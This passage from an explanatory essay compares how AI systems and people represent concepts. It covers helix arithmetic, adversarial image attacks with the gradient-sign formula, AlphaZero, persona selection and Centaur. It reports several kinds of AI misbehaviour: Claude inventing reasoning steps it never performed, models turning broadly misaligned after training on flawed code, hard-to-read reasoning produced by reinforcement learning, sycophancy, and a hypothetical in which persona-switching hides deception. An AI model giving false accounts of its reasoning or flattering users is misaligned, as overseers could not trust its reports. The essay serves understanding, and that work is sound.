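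The tracing method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The replacement network also only imperfectly reproduces the original model, so the two paths are a simplified account of what that model does.

### Numbers on a clock face

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three other language models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

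All three represent a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its positions on several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the activity for a number $a$ as a weighted combination of the entries in

$$B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big],$$

where the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry grows steadily with $a$. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and that position repeats every $T$ numbers. On the circle with period 2, for example, all the even numbers share one point and all the odd numbers share the opposite one. A line together with one circle makes a helix, so the paper calls the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

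Addition then becomes rotation, as on a clock. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so a number ending in 6 is at 216 degrees and a number ending in 9 is at 324. Adding these gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position for 5. The circle gives the correct last digit without carrying.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the two helices to the position where the model will write its answer. Middle layers combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into a number.

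To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum, then replaced its activity for the first number with the helix for a different number. If the model relies on the helix, its scores should shift toward the answer to the new sum. They shifted by 7.21 on the model's internal scoring scale, compared with 8.34 when the researchers substituted the complete activity for the new number. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms produced a shift of only 3.09, so the helix's circular components contribute to the effect.

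Even in these models, the helix explains only part of the arithmetic. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activity. Nikankin and colleagues studied the same three models and concluded that they do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a definite algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem. Networks of the same design can also use different methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite work by Zhong and colleagues on small transformers that add numbers as if on a clock face. Some use the rotation method, while others use one that the researchers named "Pizza".

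### A shared pattern that only some networks can use

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in language models of other designs and in older systems that only assign a vector to each word. They also found them without a model, in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. People write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than neighbouring numbers, so the counts repeat in tens.

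Fu and colleagues call this convergent evolution, but the systems' shared constraints come largely from people, who count in tens and like round numbers. The periods are therefore better evidence of inheritance than of a universal way to represent numbers. If people counted in eights, models would probably learn different periods.

Two networks can each place the numbers 0 to 5 along a line even if only one of them can use that pattern.

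| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position in network A** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Position in network B** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In both networks, odd numbers are placed exactly 1 higher on average than even numbers, so a test for a pattern with period 2 gives the same result for each. A cut at 0.5 separates odd from even perfectly in network A, but no cut does so in network B, because 1 and 2 are in the same place. The paper proves more generally that a linear rule can separate numbers by their remainder only if there is a periodic pattern, but that a pattern of any strength can occur in a network where no such rule does much better than guessing.

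Fu and colleagues trained several neural network designs on the same 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and tested whether a linear rule could recover a number's last digit from the network's vector for that number. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and a newer design called Gated DeltaNet scored 78. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, scored no better than chance, although its vectors had a stronger pattern with period 10 than the transformer's.

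The training data matters as well as the design. When the team replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random from the overall frequencies, the transformer still learned the periodic pattern, but the linear rule did no better than chance. The frequencies were enough to produce the pattern, but an arrangement the linear rule could use depended on how numbers appear with words and with one another.

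The team also trained models from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers needed several tokens, the models had to work out each token of the answer as a remainder after dividing by 1,000, and they developed circular representations. When every number fitted into a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation depended on the procedure the team used to adjust the weights. We should expect this if convergence depends on how few solutions a problem allows.

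Usama and Chang studied a wider range of problems and reached a compatible conclusion. They found that information shared by different language models often had no causal effect on the models' answers. They suggest that findings about how one model processes a question may apply to models of other designs, but findings about how it reasons probably won't.

### How to fool an image classifier

The apple that a classifier labelled a toaster was an adversarial image, a picture that someone has altered slightly to change a classifier's answer without changing a person's.

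The search for such a change uses the same calculation as training, except that the attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how each pixel affects the error, and adjusts the picture to increase it. One common method repeats the step

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x_k$ is the picture after $k$ steps, $y$ is its correct label and $L$ is the classifier's error. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each colour value in each pixel, whether raising it would increase the error. The attacker moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the error. The function $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original, usually more than 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. To make the classifier label the picture "toaster", the attacker instead reduces the error for that label.

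Such small changes work because there are many of them. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest permitted change to each value is about 0.031. If every change pushes the total in the same direction, the total moves by $3072\times0.05\times0.031\approx4.8$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.09. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on noise calculated to mislead it.

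Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that a picture made to fool one network often fools others, including networks of different designs, but rarely has a comparable effect on people. Networks evidently share some features that people don't rely on. As networks converge, they can therefore become either more or less similar to human perception.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, though, because an attacker can calculate the gradient exactly for a network but not for a brain. People might have similar weaknesses that no one knows how to find. They are also somewhat sensitive to these patterns. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone reported that people could guess, better than chance, how a machine had labelled images designed to fool it.

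### Mistakes that look human

Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that part of the problem was how classifiers learn. A classifier usually learns from labelled still photographs, whereas a person sees a cat from different distances and angles, through eyes that constantly make tiny movements. The researchers therefore gave their classifier each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with random shifts, noise and changes of contrast and colour.

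They also used the network's middle layers. When an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still mostly responded as they would to a dog. The team combined the layers' predictions with a rule that kept any single layer from dominating, so an attack would have to change many layers' predictions at once.

Without training on attacked pictures, the best version classified about 72% of them correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. A little training on attacked pictures raised the figures to about 78% and 51%. Ordinary classifiers get almost none right under the same attack. Many of the changes that fooled the new classifier made sense to people, as when the cloud became a mountain. Another attack turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes.

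Most of the classifier's apparent resistance to attack turned out not to be real, though *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats it as a sign that the classifier's concepts are closer to ours.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the publicly released version with stronger attacks. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The original attacks had failed because the classifier's randomness and its rule for combining layers made the gradient a poor guide, so the search got lost. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random runs and replaced the rule with a simple average while they searched. The pictures they found also fooled the original classifier. (An earlier version of their paper exaggerated the damage because a bug allowed changes ten times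 too large. Fort found the bug, and these are the corrected figures.)

Some of the successful changes still looked meaningful, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others did not. Robust classifiers tend to make mistakes that people can understand, but non-robust classifiers can make them too.

The green elephant may look recognisable to people partly because of how the search constructs its changes, and not only because of the classifier's concepts. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that attacks on ordinary classifiers also produced recognisable images when the attacker built the change from several resolutions at once.

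The experiment shows that a network's design affects the kind of mistakes it makes. But tiny changes still fooled the classifier on most pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that using several resolutions is enough to give a network our concept of an elephant. The researchers also borrowed part of the design from human eyes, so even a complete success would have been partly due to copying.

### Chess without human games

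AlphaZero is a better test of independent convergence because it learned chess without human games. Its developer, DeepMind, gave it the rules and a network with random weights. For any position, the network estimates who will win and which moves look promising. A search program uses these estimates to explore continuations and usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses. AlphaZero plays many games against itself this way, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the games' results. The improved network then makes the next search better.

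In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They took many concepts from Stockfish, a chess program whose designers had written human ideas such as king safety and mobility into its scoring rules. They added 116 more specific ones, including forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and features of pawn structure.

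For each concept, the team tried to use a linear formula to predict its value in a position from the activity in one of the network's layers. They usually fitted the formula to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They also tried to predict the concepts directly from the board, to check that the network had computed something useful. Finally, they tried to predict random numbers from the network's activity, to check that the method couldn't predict arbitrary values just because there was so much data.

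The team could predict many concepts more accurately from the network's activity than from the board. When they used the same concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning, the number and value of the pieces mattered most early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed the concepts in a very similar way. But AlphaZero's choice of openings did not follow human history, and the concepts did not fully explain what the network had learned.

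The study by McGrath and colleagues is strong evidence that people and a machine can arrive at similar representations independently. AlphaZero learned without human games, and its network started with random weights that held no chess knowledge. But the study found correlations, which the researchers acknowledge don't show that the network uses human chess concepts to choose its moves. AlphaZero's search also examines far more positions than a person could, so AlphaZero and a grandmaster may detect the same danger to a king but work out a response by very different methods.

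Chess also makes convergence easy. The rules fix what every piece can do and what counts as winning, so a player who ignores king safety will lose to one who doesn't. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that the early course of learning would matter much more in a game like *Age of Empires*, where players can combine the parts of the world in many ways. Most problems outside games are even more open-ended.

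### What grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it presumably has knowledge that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract some of it and teach it to grandmasters.

They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which suggests that the relevant knowledge appeared late in training. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activity that distinguished them:

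$$\min_v \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \geq\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every move } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activity after move $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activity after move $t$ of a worse line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, leaves most entries at zero, which keeps the concept simple.

Many directions found in this way are familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To remove them, the team tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know a concept could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not consistently express them better than human games did.

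The team also fed the network 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's games. In one late layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The extra 5% may reflect ideas that human games lack, though a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears on the board.

Four grandmasters took part in the final test, including three rated between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best in the world. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one example position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead makes a quiet queen move and regroups its pieces on the other side.

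All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles, because it never learned which ideas are supposed to matter in which positions. On that view, AlphaZero differs from human players more in how it uses concepts than in the concepts themselves.

The result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier puzzles. The study shows that people can learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge, but because the team chose concepts that another network had been able to learn, it doesn't show how much of that knowledge people can't learn.

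### Beyond human level

AlphaZero shares many basic concepts with people and seems to have added others as it grew stronger. Höfling and colleagues suggested a similar pattern for vision networks, which may share general-purpose features with the brain but build different methods on them. If this pattern is common, advanced AI could understand our concepts and still reach its conclusions by different methods.

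In chess, we can find out whether an unfamiliar idea is good by playing it out. If an AI system proposed an unfamiliar economic policy, we couldn't test it as quickly, so people would want to examine the system's reasons. Many recent language models do write out their reasoning before they answer.

That reasoning need not stay in ordinary language. Developers often improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final answer is correct. This reward does not depend on whether the intermediate steps are readable. In its January 2025 paper on the model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added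 a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly reduced performance.

In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in its reasoning in ways that were difficult to interpret. These cases show that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning that departs from normal usage. They don't show that the drift continues as models improve, or that it must happen, since developers can reward readable reasoning if they accept the drawbacks.

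Readable reasoning can also be false. Anthropic found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched features active inside the model. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. R1-Zero's mixed-language reasoning may have been a more faithful record of how it reached its answers than Claude's clear English account of carrying the 1, which describes a method Claude did not use.

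## Whether predicting human text makes a model like a human

Claude's false account of carrying the 1 resembles what a person would write, and its training began with predicting what people write. A base model reads a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. Training then penalises it by

$$L=-\log q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $q$ is the probability the model gave it. Over a large amount of text, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people continue such passages in each way. A model that gets close to this will write much as people do, because it writes by drawing tokens from its own predictions.

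The penalty depends only on the probabilities, not on how the model worked them out. Two models that gave the same probabilities would get the same penalty, even if one reasoned as people do and the other used a method no person has ever used. Human-like text is therefore evidence of how a model behaves, but it does not establish whether the model reasons as people do.

Predicting human text well takes a lot of knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 unless it can multiply. They also show a story, completed by a Claude base model, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this well, a model needs some representation of what David wants, but it doesn't need to want the job itself.

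### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that learning to predict people does not make a model resemble them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She has to learn each drunk individually, just as a language model has to predict the next word of a particular writer rather than an average one. She may become very good at acting drunk, but nobody would expect her to become drunk. She wouldn't feel drunk even if someone asked her to predict what one of them would do and then do it herself.

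Suppose that someone keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as training adjusts a network's weights. An adjustment that made her drunk would make her thinking sloppy, and she might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol. Her predictions would get worse, so the person adjusting her brain would learn to avoid that change. For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a model that predicts people's accounts of psychedelic trips to think as if it were on drugs.

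People sometimes predict others by feeling a little of what they feel. For example, a friend of Alice's might let himself get slightly angry to guess what she will do when she is angry. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but they repeat Yudkowsky's point from *Humans in Funny Suits* that one brain can serve as a template for another only if the two are alike. A network has no such template at the start of training, so it must learn from scratch how people behave.

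They add that good reasoning about an uncertain event usually keeps track of several possible outcomes rather than acting out just one. Suppose Carol, when drunk, accepts another drink 70% of the time. Carol can only say yes or no, but a predictor has a different task and does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7, which makes its average penalty about 0.61. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.99, its average penalty would be about 1.39.

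The argument is convincing about drunkenness, which makes people worse at nearly everything, including prediction. It doesn't apply to abilities, since a model that predicts mathematicians well must be able to do some mathematics, though perhaps by its own methods. Kindness and anger are harder cases. Kindness need not make a model worse at prediction, so training would not obviously remove it if it appeared. For traits like these, the argument is a reason not to assume a likeness, but it isn't a strong reason to rule one out.

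The actress also has a personality of her own before she enters the bar, whereas a network starts with random weights. Anything behind the network's performance must have come from training, and most of the early training consists of human text. The point about templates is also strongest early in training. Once a network has learned to predict millions of people, it may have general machinery for modelling a person, which it can reuse for the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still deny that the machinery determines what the model itself pursues.

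### One character out of many

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, agree that the network is not the character it portrays. But they think that the character explains much of what an AI assistant does. On their account, which they call the persona selection model, a base model learns to portray a great many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Attributing beliefs and goals to the network may be a mistake, they argue, but attributing them to the Assistant is as reasonable as attributing them to David. (They don't claim that the idea is new.)

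This would explain some odd results. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, training a model to write code with security flaws in reply to simple requests also made it express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The persona selection model explains it by asking what sort of character would write such code. In its strictest form, training works like Bayesian updating:

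$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'}P(y\mid x,c')\,P(c')}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the reply in the training data and $c$ is a possible character for the Assistant. Suppose the model starts with a 95% probability that the Assistant is honest and a 5% probability that it is malicious. If an honest programmer would write the flawed code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time, one example raises the probability of malice to about 72%. If the user had asked for flawed code, both might write it 90% of the time, and the probability of malice would stay at 5%.

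The numbers are invented, but the real experiments turned out this way. When researchers trained a model on the same flawed code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Marks and colleagues think strict Bayesian updating is probably too simple a description of post-training but captures much of what happens.

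They also point to behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to train. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Both make sense if the network was portraying a human-like character and took the portrayal too far.

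The evidence from inside the networks is stronger. Wang and colleagues found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Turning it up makes the model behave worse, and turning it down has the opposite effect. The feature is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Anthropic researchers have found similar patterns of activity, which they call persona vectors, for other character traits. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

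These experiments show that a model uses some of the same features to portray the Assistant as it uses to represent people in a text. The researchers also changed the activity of these features and saw the behaviour change, so the experiments concern part of the mechanism as well as the representation. They leave open whether a person becomes malicious, or panics, through a similar sequence of steps.

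Inheritance explains this likeness well. Marks and colleagues compare the reuse of personas to the homology of vertebrate forelimbs. They also cite an experiment in which Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the text that models first learned from. The assistants built from those models behaved better or worse to match, as we would expect if they had inherited the trait.

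The account also has to explain mistakes that no person would make. For example, some assistants have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so writes a scientist who gets it wrong. On this view, the network is portraying a competent assistant, but not well enough. This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to test on behaviour alone, because human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour can always be explained as a failed portrayal. Stronger evidence against it would be output that served some purpose other than portraying the character.

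### What may lie behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has goals of its own, and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that has become a popular image for language models. It wears the Assistant as a mask, pursues alien goals and could take the mask off. This is close to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who also call the human-like behaviour a mask and expect something very unlike a human behind it. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

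Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, both characters would be telling the truth, so studying either one would not reveal that the system as a whole was deceiving its users.

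Some of the evidence counts against the shoggoth view. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as if the sentence were part of a computer file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. If the network had strong goals of its own, we might expect to see signs of them even when it wasn't playing the Assistant.

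Another experiment suggests that post-training does more than select a character. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, Claude will solve a dice problem, and if it lands tails, Claude will write a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

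A neutral simulator should treat the coin as fair, because the Assistant has no control over it. The network itself may have come to prefer harmless tasks. Alternatively, the Assistant's preferences may affect everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

The features inside the networks are also consistent with both views. If the same feature is active when GPT-4o reads a villain's words and when it behaves like a villain, the network may have become villainous in some sense, or parts of it may have become good at portraying villains. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the second, since they allow that parts of the actress's brain will become good at acting drunk. To tell the two views apart, researchers would need situations in which the Assistant's traits and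 some other goal predict different actions.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the character to explain most behaviour. Post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, and adapting an existing persona is an easy way for a network to do what post-training demands. They cite Minder and colleagues, who found that under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. But a small number of features could matter a great deal, and current methods may be better at finding features that survive from the base model than at finding new ones. Reinforcement learning can also teach a system to pursue a goal skilfully without any human character to draw on, as it did with AlphaZero.

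The balance may therefore change as developers do more post-training. Marks and colleagues did not find that the account became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Anthropic expects that growth to continue and acknowledges that it could make models less like personas. For now, thinking of an assistant as a human-like character seems to be a good way to predict how it behaves in ordinary conversations. The character need not be a typical person, which is one way to reconcile this account with the finding that post-training makes models less human-like.

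### A model trained on psychology experiments

In most comparisons with people, the model has learned about human behaviour only indirectly, from human writing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model directly on people's choices. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain English, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In many of the experiments, people repeatedly choose between options such as slot machines and learn which pays best. The team then created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the transcripts, scoring only its predictions of the participants' choices.

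They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The table shows the average penalty for each, calculated as in ordinary training, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar experiment with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
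| Choice between three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A penalty of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a participant's actual choice a probability of about 64% ($e^{-0.44}\approx0.64$), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. For the new story, the experimenters replaced spaceships with magic carpets, which did not appear in Centaur's training data. That data also contained no experiments on logical reasoning.

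Centaur could also take part in experiments by itself. In a game with two slot machines, it scored about as well as people (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar extent. In another study, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player's moves with only 35%. Human participants had also predicted other people better than the artificial player.

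All of this evidence is about behaviour, and inheritance explains it better than convergence does. Centaur was trained on human text and then trained further to match human choices. Even without that additional training, Llama came close to the specialised models on familiar experiments. Much of the information it needed may already have been in ordinary text, or in the participant's earlier choices, which it was given before predicting the next one.

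In *Centaur*, an earlier version of the paper, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used the model's internal activity to predict fMRI scans of 94 people performing a task from the study. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. This result doesn't require a shared mechanism, since the people and the model were following the same sequence of choices and rewards. In a second test, in which people read short sentences, Centaur's additional training improved the correlation by only 0.007.

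Liu and Ding (2026) tested whether Centaur understands the experiments it predicts (*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*). They chose the four tasks on which it had done best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still outperformed those models on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. But Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, so it does use them to some extent.

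The test with the letter J is less damaging than it looks, because the text still contained the participant's earlier choices, which showed that this person was not always choosing J. A good predictor of that person should ignore the instruction. The result for sequences alone is more troubling, because it shows how much of Centaur's success on some tasks requires no knowledge of what the task is.

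Other critics tested Centaur on simpler abilities. According to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics objected because Centaur recalled far too many digits and had superhuman reaction times. Human short-term memory is very limited, and nothing in Centaur's design imposes the same limit. Centaur can therefore match people's choices where it has learned them and still differ from people on tasks where a human limit would affect the result.

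Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that a theory of the mind should rule some things out. No serious theory allows people to remember longer lists of words better than shorter ones, but a model like Centaur could learn to predict that pattern if it were trained on data showing it. Orr and colleagues also calculate that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every human choice in the data. That exaggerates the problem, because the additional training adjusted only about 105 million parameters, equal to 0.15% of the number in Llama. But that is still about ten parameters per choice, more than enough to fit patterns that have nothing to do with how people think.

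Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against what they call the ascription fallacy, which is the mistake of explaining an AI system with a theory of human cognition because the system matches human performance. They gave other language models information about one of Centaur's main tasks but no special training on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models that weren't trained on human choices could also match the fMRI data closely. Centaur's success at predicting choices and matching fMRI data is therefore not good evidence that training on human choices gave it a human mechanism.

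Centaur can still help researchers find an explanation for people's choices. In one case, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple decision rule did not. Those choices showed that people sometimes trust the most reliable expert even when most of the other experts disagree. The researchers revised the rule to allow for this, and it then fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The revised rule explains the choices in a form anyone can read, which Centaur's billions of weights do not.

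### Choosing the odd one out

A study widely covered in 2025 tried to infer how language models organise objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* recounts that Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million choices made by people and by two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision. Each choice was to pick the odd one out of three objects from a list of 1,854. The list allows about 1.06 billion possible trios, so the researchers needed a method that could work from a small sample.

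The method gives each object $i$ a list of non-negative scores, $x_i$, and treats two objects as similar if they score highly on the same dimensions. The probability that object $k$ is the odd one out is then

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}.$$

Suppose the only dimensions are "animal" and "metal". A dog and a wolf each score 2 for animal and 0 for metal, and a teapot scores 0 and 2. The product for the dog and the wolf is 4, and the product for each of the other two pairs is 0, so the teapot is the odd one out with a probability of about 96%. A computer adjusts the scores until they predict the recorded choices well, while a penalty keeps most scores near zero.

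This produced 66 dimensions for each model and for people. Many of the models' dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", were easy to interpret, and they corresponded closely to the human ones. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions derived from human choices, including "metallic or artificial", "food-related" and "red". The models' scores also matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

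The researchers' method derived the 66 dimensions from the models' choices, although The Independent's *AI sometimes thinks like humans, scientists reveal* described the models as creating the dimensions themselves. The direct evidence is therefore about behaviour, and the models' representations are inferred from it. The inference is reasonable, because a simple set of dimensions that predicts so many choices probably reflects something about how the models organise objects. But the method would produce the same dimensions for any system that made the same choices, whatever happened inside it, so the study shows nothing about the mechanism behind those choices. The researchers also said that the models' representations are "not identical to human ones".

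ChatGPT-3.5 could easily have inherited this likeness from human writing, in which dogs and wolves appear in similar contexts and teapots appear in others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and two GPT models rated 4,442 words. The models resembled people closely on qualities such as emotion, but less closely on what things feel like to the senses or how people move when using them. This fits the inheritance explanation, because we would expect text to carry the least information about those sensory and physical qualities. GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, and the improvement was associated with its having also learned from images.

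Vision networks provide a partial check, because they can make the same choices from pictures alone. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), networks trained on images with text, and one trained on a very large image collection, generally matched people's choices better than networks trained on ImageNet did. The network trained on the large collection shows that a close match doesn't require training on captions, but its training images were labeled with categories that people had chosen.

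## How selection by human comfort makes AI seem human

Selection by human comfort can make an AI seem more human without changing how it thinks. It happens when people keep and strengthen AI behaviour because they find it familiar, pleasant or reassuring. A base model can write like almost anyone whose words were in its training data, including people who are rude, bored or drunk, but the assistants companies build from base models are nearly always patient, polite and eager to help. People chose that manner, some by rewarding replies they liked during training and others by going back to the assistants they enjoyed.

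### Who does the selecting

Selection starts with raters, who in preference training typically see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A rater who can't check the facts may judge by tone. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, analysed a large set of these comparisons and found that whether a reply agreed with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

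Raters can't judge every reply a model writes during training, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict what raters would choose and score replies in their place. Any of the raters' tastes that it learns also affect the scores of replies they never read.

Developers also choose a character for the assistant. In 2024, Anthropic described how it trained Claude 3 to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude wrote several replies to a message and ranked them by how well they fitted the traits, and Anthropic trained it on the rankings. No raters took part in this step, but researchers picked the traits and checked how each one affected Claude's behavior. They decided against a character that adopts the views of whoever it is talking to because they considered this pandering. Developers can therefore also select against traits that make users comfortable.

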